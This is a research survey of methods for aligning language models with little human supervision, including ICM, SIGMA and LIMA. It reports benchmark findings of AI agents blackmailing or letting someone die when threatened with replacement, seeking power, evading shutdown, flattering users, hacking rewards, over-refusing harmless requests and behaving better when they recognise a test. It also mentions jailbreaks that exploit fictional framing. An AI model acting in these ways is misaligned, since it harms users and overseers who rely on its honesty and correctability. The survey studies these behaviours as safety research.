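Computing time was another obstacle. Wen and colleagues report that ICM needs two to four steps per example, but at each step the model must reassess all the examples labeled so far. Labeling 256 examples took hours on four H200 processors, while the simpler method labeled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

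ICM's labels are still useful despite these results. When Wen and colleagues replaced them with randomly altered labels of the same accuracy, performance dropped, so the pattern of the labels matters as well as how many are right. But a procedure that takes much less computation can find labels that are about as useful on these benchmarks.

### The assistant experiment

Anthropic's preference data includes examples that are thousands of tokens long, so a prompt can't hold many of them. Wen and colleagues therefore used a version of ICM that replaces prompting with fine-tuning. It divides the data into parts, trains the base model on the current labels of all but one part, and uses the resulting model to relabel the remaining part. Where labels conflict, it keeps the one the model is most confident about and changes the others to match.

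The researchers used this version to label 5,000 preference pairs and trained a reward model on them, starting from Claude 4 Sonnet's base model. They then trained an assistant with 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. In each episode, the assistant answered a prompt and received a score. The comparison assistant went through the same process with human labels of the quality Anthropic uses for its products. The two assistants scored equally on average, but the one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on math and code.

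Tests of the reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs, help explain the weaker areas. With 5,000 pairs, the unsupervised Claude 4 Sonnet reward model averaged 0.79, less than its human-supervised counterpart. Most of the reward models were near chance on two difficult test sets, one of which covered math, but the human-supervised Sonnet model reached 0.66. For those test sets, people had apparently supplied information that the base model lacked or that ICM couldn't bring out. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, ICM did slightly better than human labels. ICM also had a clear advantage when human labels were scarce, since training on 5,000 pairs labeled by ICM gave better results than training on 512 labeled by people.

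Another Anthropic reward model, presumably trained on human preferences, scored the two assistants. The evaluation therefore relied on human supervision even though the assistant's training labels did not. The scores also reflect any faults in the reward model. If it overrates cautious answers, for example, an assistant that refuses too often would score well on safety. But a model trained on Anthropic's human preferences might be expected to favor the twin, which makes the tie somewhat more convincing.

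A tie with the twin also doesn't mean the assistant is as good as a released product. An earlier version of the paper described a smaller experiment, with 20,000 episodes, in which the assistant trained without human labels won 60% of comparisons with its twin. The public Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had much more training, won 92% against the same twin.

### Preferences a model can't guess

ICM can only bring out concepts that are already salient to the base model, meaning that the model readily uses them to interpret the examples. Wen and colleagues demonstrated this with an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, which ICM failed to find. Many other preferences would divide the same poems just as coherently, and nothing makes this one more salient to a base model. A developer with an unusual policy would have to state it in the prompt or provide labels. Wen and colleagues suggest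 using ICM to complement Constitutional AI by judging which response better follows a written principle.

A model may know little about the values of some groups of people. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) used ICM to infer how people in 13 countries would answer survey questions. (Shi Feng also co-wrote the ICM paper.) They then put the inferred answers in a chat model's prompt as examples and asked it new questions about the same country. The model matched the majority answer 71.7% of the time, compared with 71.2% when given real survey answers. With examples that were equally accurate but less coherent, it scored about eight points lower, similar to its score with no examples.

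Some failures don't show up in the averages. The inferred answers did not significantly help for Nigeria or Russia, and they made the results for Brazil worse. In a separate test on US politics, they helped for Democrats and Republicans but not for independents. On three of four datasets, the smallest model tested, with 7 billion parameters, did worse with ICM's examples than with no examples.

A little human input improved ICM's accuracy. Mahbub and colleagues took the real answers to the four questions ICM was least certain about, held those labels fixed, and ran the search again. Accuracy for Nigeria rose by about 33 points to 70%, compared with 42% when the questions were chosen at random. The test covered three countries and few questions, so the size of the gain may not carry over, but it suggests a practical compromise in which people label only the cases that are hardest for the model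 to fit with the rest.

### Moral judgments

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice." On a sample from Norm Bank, a collection of crowdsourced judgments, ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate with all four models tested. On ETHICS, a benchmark divided by moral theory, ICM raised the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama from 65% to 86% on everyday morality, but only from 52% to 60% on questions about which outcome is more pleasant.

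The authors conclude that base models have latent moral reasoning abilities, but the evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that base models can predict common moral opinions. Norm Bank's creators present it as a record of what participants thought, and the ETHICS scenarios came largely from English-speaking workers in three countries. Both datasets are public, so contamination is possible here too. The comparison with human labels is also uneven, because the models trained on human labels started as chat models, while those trained on ICM's labels started as base models.

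Alizadeh and colleagues also report that ICM cut "social bias" errors to 4.1%, from 11.97% for base models and 9.85% for chat models. This test checks whether a model affirms the same human rights for 213 groups of people. A method that rewards predictable labels has a built-in advantage here, because giving every group the same answer is very predictable. Some of the counted errors may also be accurate answers. The statements include present-day claims about the right to leave one's country, and the groups include people from North Korea, so a model that correctly describes North Korean policy would be marked wrong.

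In a final experiment, Alizadeh and colleagues trained an assistant with a reward model based on ICM's labels, and it won 71.7% of comparisons with an assistant trained on human labels. They don't identify the judge. If the judge was the reward model based on ICM's labels, we would expect the first assistant to win, because it was trained to score well on that model.

### Coherent labels for the wrong concept

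Even when a set of labels fits together well, it may track something other than the truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, made this objection to an earlier method, contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS takes a question, adds "Yes" to one copy and "No" to another, and trains a small classifier on the language model's internal activity as it reads each copy. Let $p^+$ and $p^-$ be the classifier's probabilities that the "Yes" and "No" versions are true. Training minimizes

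$$\big[p^+ - (1-p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+,p^-)^2.$$

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second discourages fifty-fifty answers. Let $h$ be any yes-or-no property of the question, coded as 1 or 0, such as whether it has an even number of words. A classifier with $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1-h$ makes both terms zero. A classifier that tracks truth therefore scores no better than one that tracks word count, and what the classifier learns depends on which property is most prominent inside the model.

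Farquhar and colleagues confirmed the problem in experiments that added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about movie reviews. CCS and two similar methods then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and often learned to detect the added word instead. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the methods predicted Alice's opinion. The researchers expected later methods to avoid distractions as crude as "Banana" but still to confuse a model's knowledge with the beliefs of people it can imitate, because those beliefs are consistent too.

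Wen and colleagues reply that mutual predictability solves this problem, and ICM did beat CCS, scoring 77.0% against 67.0% on GSM8K and 68.0% against 53.0% on Alpaca. The proof about CCS also doesn't apply to ICM, since a base model would struggle to predict labels that depend on word count. But a base model can easily predict a political party's views from a few examples, and Mahbub and colleagues relied on this when they used ICM to infer the opinions of Democrats and Republicans. A base model contains many coherent points of view, so something besides coherence has to pick out the right one.

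*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical defense of this approach. It treats coherence as a preference for behavior that has a short description under the pretrained model, and argues that a pretrained model gives the best worst-case guarantee of any starting point available in practice. That guarantee depends on how good the model's predictions are, and a false belief common in the training text could have a shorter description than the truth.

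Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a range of methods on harder data. They included reusing a model's predictions as examples, which takes less compute than ICM, but did not run ICM itself. When they added a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution to a math problem, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. When they asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods' labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

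The unsupervised methods were also poor at ranking safe computer commands above malicious ones when at least 99% of the commands in the training set were safe. Most safety data is likely to be similarly unbalanced. The methods were about as confident about political value judgments, which have no agreed answer, as they were about math.

Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed. Developers have the most reason to use unsupervised labels when people can't check the answers, but then they also have no test set that would reveal a coherent mistake.

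## SIGMA: a model that builds its own safety training from a Model Spec

ICM relies on the base model to favor one coherent point of view among the many it can imitate. For SIGMA, published in October 2026, Zhang and colleagues instead described the intended point of view in a Model Spec, a document about how a model should behave and why. Qwen 3.6-27B then generated situations to test its understanding of the document, wrote the grading criteria and graded its own answers.

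People supplied the Model Spec, a list of 12 domains, descriptions of three threats and the prompts that ran the process, but no example tasks or answers. In a test where an AI agent learns that it will be replaced, the rate of harmful actions such as blackmail fell from 79.1% to 3.8%.

### The Model Spec and the threats

The Model Spec draws on Anthropic's constitution for Claude and has eight principles in three chapters. The chapter on safety covers respecting human oversight, staying within authorized limits and avoiding irreversible actions. The chapter on ethics covers honesty and forbids breaking a rule to get a good result. The chapter on helpfulness includes a warning against needless refusals. Safety comes first in a genuine conflict, followed by ethics. Most of the text explains the reasons for the principles.

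The domains range from medicine to creative writing. The first threat is a user who may have bad intentions. The second is material the model reads during a task, such as an email or web page, which may contain planted instructions. The third is the model itself, which may try to protect its own goals or avoid oversight.

### From a contrast to a pair of tasks

For each threat, the model first wrote contrasts between good and bad behavior, each at most a dozen words and with no setting. An invented example is "reports the failed test vs quietly reruns it until it passes." The model then turned each contrast into a scenario of one or two sentences in an assigned domain. Starting with the contrast is meant to vary the decision, since a model that starts with settings may repeat the same decision in a hospital and then a bank. A separate call to the same model removed repetitive or unsuitable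 scenarios, leaving 935.

Next, the model worked as an agent that could run commands and edit files. It had to write two tasks from each scenario that differed in one decisive fact, so that the right response was full assistance in one and some restraint in the other. A model trained only on tasks that call for restraint could learn to refuse anything that resembles a safety test.

Zhang and colleagues print one pair in full. In it, an assistant manages data for an ecological project in the Great Basin, and it runs faster if it keeps old datasets in its working context. A scientist asks for an analysis that combines an old dataset with current data, and the project lead approves.

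| | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive fact | The lead says the assistant may keep the old data for future queries | The lead approves a single analysis and does not authorize keeping the data |
| Intended behavior | Do the analysis and keep the data | Do the analysis and do not keep the data |
| A tempting mistake | Clearing the data anyway, to be safe | Keeping the data because the system runs faster |

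Each task has its own rubric of six pass-or-fail criteria. For the second task, a response must deliver the analysis, recognize the limits of the approval and leave the old data out of its working context afterward. It should also suggest how to handle similar requests in future.

The rubric for the first task is debatable because it could fail a cautious response that follows the Model Spec. The lead permitted keeping the data but did not require it, yet a response that clears the data fails two of the six criteria. The Model Spec also advises against acquiring resources beyond what a task needs, even when a user offers them.

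### How the model checked its own tasks

Along with each task, the agent wrote one good response and about two bad ones. It then submitted the pair for three checks, with the same model as the judge:

1. The good response must pass every criterion, and each bad response must fail the criteria the agent said it would.
2. Neither the rubric nor the good response may contradict the Model Spec.
3. The model attempts the tasks without seeing the Model Spec, and at least one attempt must fail part of its rubric.

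If a pair failed, the agent received an explanation and could revise the pair, up to a fixed number of submissions. Of the 7,480 attempts (eight for each of the 935 scenarios), 7,137 produced an accepted pair, which gave 14,274 training prompts. The 95% acceptance rate could mean that the revisions worked well or that the judge was lenient.

The third check removes tasks that are too easy, but it can't distinguish a hard task from a bad rubric. If a criterion is unreasonable, a sensible answer will fail it, and the task will appear suitably difficult.

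### The rubric reward and the spec reward

The model graded responses in two ways during training. Let $c_j$ be 1 if a response meets criterion $j$ of its rubric and 0 otherwise, and let $s_k$ be 1 if it follows section $k$ of the Model Spec and 0 otherwise. Then

$$R_{\text{rubric}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} c_j, \qquad R_{\text{spec}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k, \qquad R = R_{\text{rubric}} \cdot R_{\text{spec}}.$$

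Here $M$ is the number of criteria and $K$ is the number of sections the judge marks as relevant, out of 11 (the eight principles and the three chapter introductions). Each call to the judge covers one criterion or one section, and includes the response but not the reasoning that led to it.

Suppose a response to the second task keeps the data because the system runs faster. The agent's notes on such a response list four failed criteria, so its rubric reward is at most 2/6. If five sections are relevant and the response violates one, its spec reward is 0.8, and the product is at most about 0.27. Multiplication prevents a high score on one measure from making up for a very low score on the other. A response that scores 1 on one measure and 0 on the other would get 0.5 if the scores were averaged, but it gets 0 when they are multiplied.

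The formula gives every criterion the same weight. The rubric marks keeping the data as a "hard fail", but doing so lowers the score no more than not suggesting a procedure for future requests.

Zhang and colleagues used these grades to train two models. For the fine-tuned one, SIGMA-SFT, Qwen generated 16 answers to each prompt, with the Model Spec in its context and instructions to cite the relevant principles. The researchers discarded answers that violated the Spec and kept the one with the highest rubric reward from the rest. They then trained Qwen on the prompt, reasoning and answer, without the Model Spec. This method is filtered context distillation, much like Dromedary's principle engraving, except that Dromedary's developers removed the reasoning before training.

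The reinforcement learning version, SIGMA-RL, started again from the original Qwen. The model wrote eight responses to each prompt, and training made those with an above-average product $R$ more likely. If all eight received the same reward, the model learned almost nothing from that prompt.

### Deliberative Alignment and the other comparisons

The fine-tuned version closely resembles an earlier method from OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024). OpenAI started with a reasoning model trained to be helpful but without any safety data. It put the relevant human-written safety policy in the prompt, collected the model's reasoning and answers, and trained the model on them with the policy removed. It then used reinforcement learning, with a reward model that was given the policies.

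In Constitutional AI, the principles only help produce the training data. Deliberative Alignment also trains the model to recall the text of its policies and reason about them. In OpenAI's example, a user asks in a simple cipher for a payment method that police can't trace. The o1 model decodes the message, considers the policy on helping with wrongdoing, and refuses.

Zhang and colleagues built a version of Deliberative Alignment that used no outside data. Qwen wrote 14,976 prompts directly from the same domains and threats, without paired tasks or rubrics, and answered each one once with the Model Spec in view. For Constitutional AI, they reproduced only the critique-and-revision stage, with the Model Spec as the constitution. They also trained Qwen on STAR-1, a set of carefully selected safety prompts with supervision from two outside models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. Including some harmless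 requests added to limit refusals, this training set had about 1,900 examples.

### Results on four safety tests

Four benchmarks measured safety:

- **AgentHarm** gives an agent 176 harmful tasks and 176 harmless ones that need the same tools, and scores how much of each it completes.
- **Agentic Misalignment** makes the model an email agent that is about to be replaced and can respond with blackmail, by leaking information or by letting someone die.
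- **InstrumentalEval** has 76 scenarios that invite power-seeking behavior such as deception or evading shutdown.
- **SycophancyEval** challenges the model's answers to factual questions and measures how often it ends with the correct one.

| Model | AgentHarm, harmful tasks (lower is better) | AgentHarm, harmless tasks (higher is better) | Agentic Misalignment (lower is better) | InstrumentalEval (lower is better) | SycophancyEval (higher is better) |
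|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen | 22.6 | 76.6 | 79.1 | 56.6 | 84.2 |
| STAR-1 | 16.3 | 65.3 | 27.2 | 52.6 | 83.6 |
| Constitutional AI | 26.0 | 78.3 | 35.3 | 50.0 | 82.5 |
| Deliberative Alignment | 15.5 | 71.8 | 11.6 | 22.4 | 86.7 |
| SIGMA-SFT | 14.8 | 76.7 | 3.8 | 19.7 | 86.3 |
| SIGMA-RL | 14.9 | 76.9 | 9.0 | 28.9 | 85.9 |

The improvement carried over to a different kind of task. The training data contained only written dilemmas, each with a single response, while AgentHarm and Agentic Misalignment require a series of actions. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic graded the four tests, so the results don't depend on Qwen grading its own answers.

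SIGMA-SFT clearly did better than the original model on Agentic Misalignment and InstrumentalEval. It probably improved on AgentHarm too, but its gain on SycophancyEval is small enough to be due to chance.

Its advantage over Deliberative Alignment is less certain. The 95% confidence intervals overlap on every measure except Agentic Misalignment, and nearly all of that difference comes from the blackmail scenario, where the rates were 9.0% for SIGMA and 30.0% for Deliberative Alignment. Agentic Misalignment consists of three scenarios, each repeated 300 times, so the results are precise for those scenarios but provide little evidence of how the model would behave in others.

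Zhang and colleagues attribute SIGMA's lead to its prompts and rubrics, but SIGMA-SFT also trained on the best of 16 answers for each prompt, while the Deliberative Alignment model trained on the only answer generated. The researchers skipped filtering for Deliberative Alignment because the judge had approved every answer in a pilot. Training on SIGMA's prompts with one unfiltered answer each would help separate the two explanations.

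The training had little effect on refusals of harmless requests. On XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, the refusal rate went from 1.2% to 0.8% for SIGMA-SFT and to 1.6% for SIGMA-RL, a change of one prompt each. Most capability scores were stable, but some fell slightly. SIGMA-SFT fell from 85.2% to 82.0% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 86.8% to 84.7% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. SIGMA-RL fell from 91.5% to 88.4% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

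### Which parts of SIGMA mattered

Both rewards were necessary. With the spec reward alone, the AgentHarm harm score rose from the original model's 22.6 to 26.7. With the rubric reward alone, it fell to 16.1, but the training did little to improve results on Agentic Misalignment. Broad principles may be too easy to satisfy, as the pilot for Deliberative Alignment suggests. If the judge approves nearly every response, the spec reward can't separate better responses from worse ones. A rubric can separate them, but only on the points its author thought to include.

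Removing the checks and revisions also raised Agentic Misalignment, from 9.0% to 20.3%, when the researchers trained SIGMA-RL on the agent's first valid drafts. The increase again came from the blackmail scenario. The AgentHarm harm score hardly changed (14.4, compared with 14.9).

The amount of data mattered much less. SIGMA-SFT's Agentic Misalignment rate was already down to 9.8% with one attempt per scenario, and was 1.1% with two, 3.3% with four and 3.8% with eight. One attempt per scenario yields roughly 1,800 prompts, and with those SIGMA did about as well on this test as Deliberative Alignment did with 14,976.

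The content of the Model Spec affected the balance between safety and usefulness. A version without the chapter on helpfulness reduced misalignment the most but cut the score on AgentHarm's harmless tasks from 76.6 to 66.8. A version with only that chapter did little to reduce harm on AgentHarm. Reducing the document to the titles of its principles weakened the safety gains. Replacing the explanations with detailed rules gave roughly the same results as the original, so detail may matter more than whether the document gives reasons or rules.

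SIGMA also depends on the model reasoning before it answers. With reasoning turned off, SIGMA-SFT's Agentic Misalignment rate rose from 3.8% to 38.4%, still well below the original model's 84.0% under the same conditions. Turning reasoning off lowered InstrumentalEval scores, however. The original model's rate fell from 56.6% to 17.1% without any safety training, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to more refusals. A low score on that benchmark can therefore reflect more refusals rather than better judgment.

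### What could go wrong

SIGMA relies on its starting model, which is already post-trained, to reason about principles and criticize its own work. Zhang and colleagues ran only one round. They suggest that the improved model could design better tasks for a second round, but in *Step-On-Feet Tuning*, repeated rounds eventually made the models worse.

The model may also recognize that it is being tested. In one InstrumentalEval scenario, an AI without human oversight organizes a climate conference and considers covert ways to handle skeptics who plan to attend. In its reasoning, SIGMA-SFT called the scenario a "classic jailbreak/adversarial prompt" and cited several principles by number. The original model also answered safely. Recognizing manipulation is often useful, but if a model behaves well *because* a situation looks artificial, its test scores will overstate its safety in real use.

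A flaw in the Model Spec, or in the model's reading of it, would affect the tasks, rubrics and grades. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) analyzes a simplified version of this problem, in which a model writes $k$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If higher-scoring answers are more likely to be misaligned, selection makes misalignment more common, and a larger $k$ makes it worse. In the extreme case where 10% of answers have a flaw that the judge always prefers, the best of 16 will have the flaw with probability $1 - 0.9^{16}$, or about 81%. If the judge always penalizes the flaw, the same selection almost eliminates it.

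Africa and Mani fine-tuned models to misbehave in known ways, then trained them further with seven methods that reward agreement with their own outputs or internal states. This generally reduced reward hacking but increased sycophancy, which fell in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method. They suggest that self-training weakens unstable bad habits and strengthens stable ones. Training on model-written answers, without selecting among them, explained much of the improvement. SIGMA did not increase sycophancy, but its starting model had no deliberately planted flaw, and its judge had a written standard that includes honesty.

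*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) recommends that people review such systems using checks independent of the model, its reward and its task generator. In SIGMA, one model fills all three roles. A human review of a few hundred task pairs would show how often the rubrics are debatable, like the one in the Great Basin example.

### Self-generated preferences and self-written guidelines

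Self-Alignment Optimization (SAO) applies a similar process to ordinary helpfulness. In *Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemma-2-9B-it write each request as a different persona. The model then wrote two answers to every request, chose the better one and was trained on its choices. On AlpacaEval 2.0, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 38.1% to 66.0%, or from 51.1% to 69.2% after correction for response length. Without personas, 45.7% of the requests were repeats, compared with 0.7% when personas were used.

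Yin and colleagues found that the quality of the judge mattered more than who wrote the answers. They report that, in a smaller experiment, Gemma's win rate was 74.0% after training on its own judgments and 52.8% after training on GPT-4o's. Corrected for answer length, the rates were 70.3% and 63.4%, and training on GPT-4o mini's judgments gave a slightly higher rate than either, at 71.5%. SAO has no written standard comparable to a Model Spec, and the researchers did not test whether the model refused harmful requests.

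A model can also write the safety standard. In *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), people supply a small set of prompts labeled harmful or benign. A Qwen3 model generates more prompts like them and drafts a guideline for telling the two kinds apart. It then revises the guideline four times, using the prompts it got wrong, and keeps the version that scores best in its own evaluation.

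Wang and colleagues tested the guidelines on WildJailbreak, which contains disguised harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them. Their score averages the share of harmful requests that get a safe response and the share of harmless requests that the model doesn't refuse. The 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 72.6% to 96.0% with its own guideline in the prompt, but stayed at 72.6% with a version of Dromedary's method.

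The 4-billion-parameter model wrote a less effective guideline. The model scored 77.6% with it, compared with 86.0% with a prompt based on OpenAI's usage policies. Under this guideline, a clearly fictional setting was a reason to answer, an exception that jailbreaks often exploit. When the researchers gave the small model the 8-billion-parameter model's guideline, its score rose to 92.8%, which shows that it could apply a better guideline than the one it had written.

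Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter model to behave this way without the guideline in its prompt raised its rate of safe responses to harmful prompts from 48.6% to 90.0%. But the share of benign prompts it answered fell from 96.7% to 83.3%. Attacks that adapted to the fine-tuned model still succeeded on 51% to 58% of the harmful requests tested.

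## How much human input the methods remove

Zhang and colleagues describe SIGMA as a case in which human input comes down to the Model Spec. Papers on the other methods make similar claims, and their headline figures look tiny beside the 77,000 prompts usually quoted for InstructGPT:

| System | Starting model | Headline human input |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | GPT-3, a base model | 175 tasks |
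| Dromedary | LLaMA, a base model | 195 prompts, 16 principles and 5 worked examples |
| Constitutional AI | An assistant trained with RLHF to be helpful | 32 principles, no harmlessness labels |
| Humpback | LLaMA, a base model | 3,200 instructions with responses |
| ICM | Claude 4 Sonnet's base model | No preference labels |
| SIGMA | Qwen 3.6-27B, already an assistant | A Model Spec, 12 domains and 3 threats |

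Ranking the rows by size would be a mistake, because a principle takes more thought than a label, and a method that needs no labels can still need a lot of other material. Constitutional AI, for example, also used 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.

### What the headline figures leave out

Sun and colleagues wrote only 20 of Dromedary's 195 prompts and used Self-Instruct's 175 seed tasks for the rest. Their count of 216 items omits the 910 pairs, adapted from the Vicuna project, that taught Dromedary its name and origin. Including those pairs would raise the total to 1,126, but they probably had little effect on Dromedary's other behavior. The handwritten prompt that asked for long answers matters more because it influenced all 358,777 responses in the final training set. The two sample conversations used in the evaluation affected only Dromedary's test results.

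Humpback's 3,200 seed examples came from a much larger human effort. Li and colleagues used only responses that Open Assistant's annotators had ranked first, so people had also written and ranked the lower-ranked responses. Sun and colleagues report 161,000 annotations in the whole collection. A developer without such a collection would have to pay for the lower-ranked responses too, or accept lower-quality seed data.

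People also wrote Humpback's web text, which made up most of what the assistant learned to imitate. The 41,821 selected passages average 1,663 characters, or about 70 million characters in total, compared with about 3.4 million in the seed responses. The method still saved annotation, because nobody had to write those pages for Humpback.

For ICM, people supplied the prompts, the pairs of responses to compare, a rule that two opposite verdicts can't both be true, and a one-line task description: "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B." Wen and colleagues expect that in practice people would still have to write a constitution and check that the model interprets it as intended.

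SIGMA leaves the most human input uncounted. Zhang and colleagues adapted their Model Spec from Anthropic's constitution and a document by other researchers, and added the chapter on helpfulness. More importantly, they started with an assistant that had already been through post-training, so any human data Qwen's developers used in that training is part of SIGMA's supervision. The method therefore removes human labels from one round of safety training, which is a much smaller reduction in human input than building an assistant without them.

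### Design, trials and testing

The headline figures cover training material. People also did work that never entered a training set:

| System | During development | To test the result |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | Checked 200 generated examples | Wrote 252 tasks and rated the answers |
| Dromedary | Read early answers and found them too short or indirect | Reused existing tests, with models grading the written answers |
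| Humpback | Labeled 250 web pairs | Had 29 raters compare assistants |
| ICM | Adjusted a search setting for some datasets | Used about 3,700 human labels for the Alpaca test |
| SIGMA | Prepared five versions of the Model Spec | Reused existing tests, with models as graders |

For *Self-Instruct*, people wrote more tasks to test the model than to train it. The ICM figure comes from 933 test comparisons, each with four human labels. The training set for the same task had 2,048 examples and needed no human labels.

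Some of this is research work that only has to be done once. A developer who reuses Self-Instruct can copy its prompts without repeating the trials that produced them. Testing is harder to skip because each new model can fail in its own way. A developer who has removed people from training also has fewer chances to notice these failures.

### LIMA and its thousand examples

These methods can use so little human data only if the base model already has most of what an assistant needs. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested this by fine-tuning the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 pairs of prompts and responses, with no reinforcement learning. They took 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit group for fiction, wrote 200 themselves, and adapted 50 from Super-NaturalInstructions.

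Crowdworkers compared the resulting model, also called LIMA, with other assistants on 300 prompts. They preferred its answer or saw no significant difference in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4 and 65% of those with text-davinci-003. The researchers also graded 50 of its answers, rating half excellent and finding that six failed to do what the prompt asked.

Zhou and colleagues took this as support for their superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training mainly teaches it which format to use when responding to people.

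The figure of 1,000 examples also leaves out some human work. The 200 examples written for the project make up only about a tenth of the training text. For Stack Exchange, the researchers kept only top answers with a score of at least 10, so users' votes served some of the same purpose as the paid rankings used for InstructGPT. They then removed answers that were too short, too long or written in the first person. In a test with a smaller model and 2,000 Stack Exchange examples, filtering the data raised the average grade by half a point on a six-point scale.

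In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx objected that LIMA's tests mostly rewarded style. They trained one copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on LIMA's data and another on 1,000 examples of grade-school math. On new math problems, the LIMA-trained copy got 14.7% right and the math-trained copy got 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, it preferred the LIMA-trained copy 84.4% of the time and the math-trained copy 0.24% of the time.

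The researchers also sorted the models' mistakes by type. About 100 examples were enough to fix most formatting errors, while reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew. So a small dataset may be enough to make a model sound like an assistant, and a developer who relies on a model judge could miss how many reasoning errors remain.

### URIAL and prompting without training

A prompt can produce some of the same behavior without training. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) first measured how much a trained assistant differs from its base model. They had a Llama 2 chat model answer 1,000 prompts. At each token, they gave the base model the prompt and the answer so far, and checked how it ranked the token the chat model had chosen. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. Many of the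 exceptions were stylistic or cautionary words, such as "However," "Here" and "sorry."

This is weaker evidence than it looks. The base model always had the chat model's answer up to that point, so it never had to start a good response on its own. A few tokens can also determine the rest of an answer. An answer that begins with "sorry" will probably be a refusal, and the base model may predict every later word just as the chat model does.

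Lin and colleagues then built URIAL, a 1,011-token prompt containing a description of a good assistant and three example answers. OpenAI models graded the responses from 1 to 5 on six qualities. With URIAL, the base Mistral-7B averaged 4.63, compared with 4.44 for Mistral's own instruction-tuned version. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 4.74 with URIAL, compared with 4.67 for its chat version. The smallest Llama 2 scored slightly lower with URIAL than its chat version did.

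URIAL also relies on more human input than its three examples. Its designers modeled the answers on the style of ChatGPT and GPT-4, with an engaging opening, a numbered list and a summary. They adapted the prompt's description from the one Meta supplied for Llama 2's chat models. They knew what to put in the prompt partly because other developers had already paid people to say which responses they liked.

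Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested URIAL on more models, using MT-Bench. In most cases it did worse than the developer's own assistant, and the gap was much wider on follow-up requests:

| Model | First turn, URIAL | First turn, trained assistant | Second turn, URIAL | Second turn, trained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
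| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

The prompt contained no follow-up requests, which explains part of the gap. When Zhao and colleagues added a second turn to each example, the second-turn score of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 rose from 5.31 to 6.44. The model's official assistant version scored 7.73.

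They also found that the examples contributed less to URIAL's success than its designers had concluded. URIAL always picks the most likely next token and penalizes repetition. With those settings and no examples, a Mistral base model scored 6.61 on the first turn, compared with 7.00 with the full prompt.

Bad examples can be worse than none. Llama 3.1 scored 7.81 with six good examples and 6.25 with none. When the researchers paired each answer with the wrong question, it scored 2.13. Self-Instruct's training data was still useful despite many wrong answers, but those were mostly attempts at the right task, whereas the mismatched answers had nothing to do with the questions.

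### Poems, recipes and chess games

Hewitt and colleagues trained a base model on responses without instructions. They also trained models on a single kind of task, and compared each model with a copy of the same base model trained on LIMA's data.

| Training data | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Math solutions | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
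| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A model trained only to write poems would still produce a recipe or a biography when asked for one. This result goes further than LIMA's, because nobody had shown the model the right format for those requests. Training on chess games had almost no effect, perhaps because they contain so little ordinary language.

Losing three-quarters of comparisons is still a poor result for an assistant. The poems brought out a general habit of answering, but they contained no information about how long an answer should be, when to admit ignorance or what to refuse. Those choices take up most of a list of principles.

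### Bringing out an ability or adding one

The dispute over LIMA is partly about what it means for a base model to "have" an ability. The program-length measure from Vergara-Browne and colleagues offers one answer. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they write

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\},$$

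where $P_\theta$ is a program that can use the model. A small value means that the model needs little extra information to do the task well. LIMA's examples and URIAL's prompt are both candidates for such a program, which puts them on one scale.

A base model can need a program several orders of magnitude longer than a post-trained model does to reach strong performance. Post-training may therefore add little that the base model couldn't already do in principle, yet still make a great practical difference.

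Like the headline figures, the measure also includes only the finished program, not the work of finding it, which can take months of trials even when the result is a page of text.

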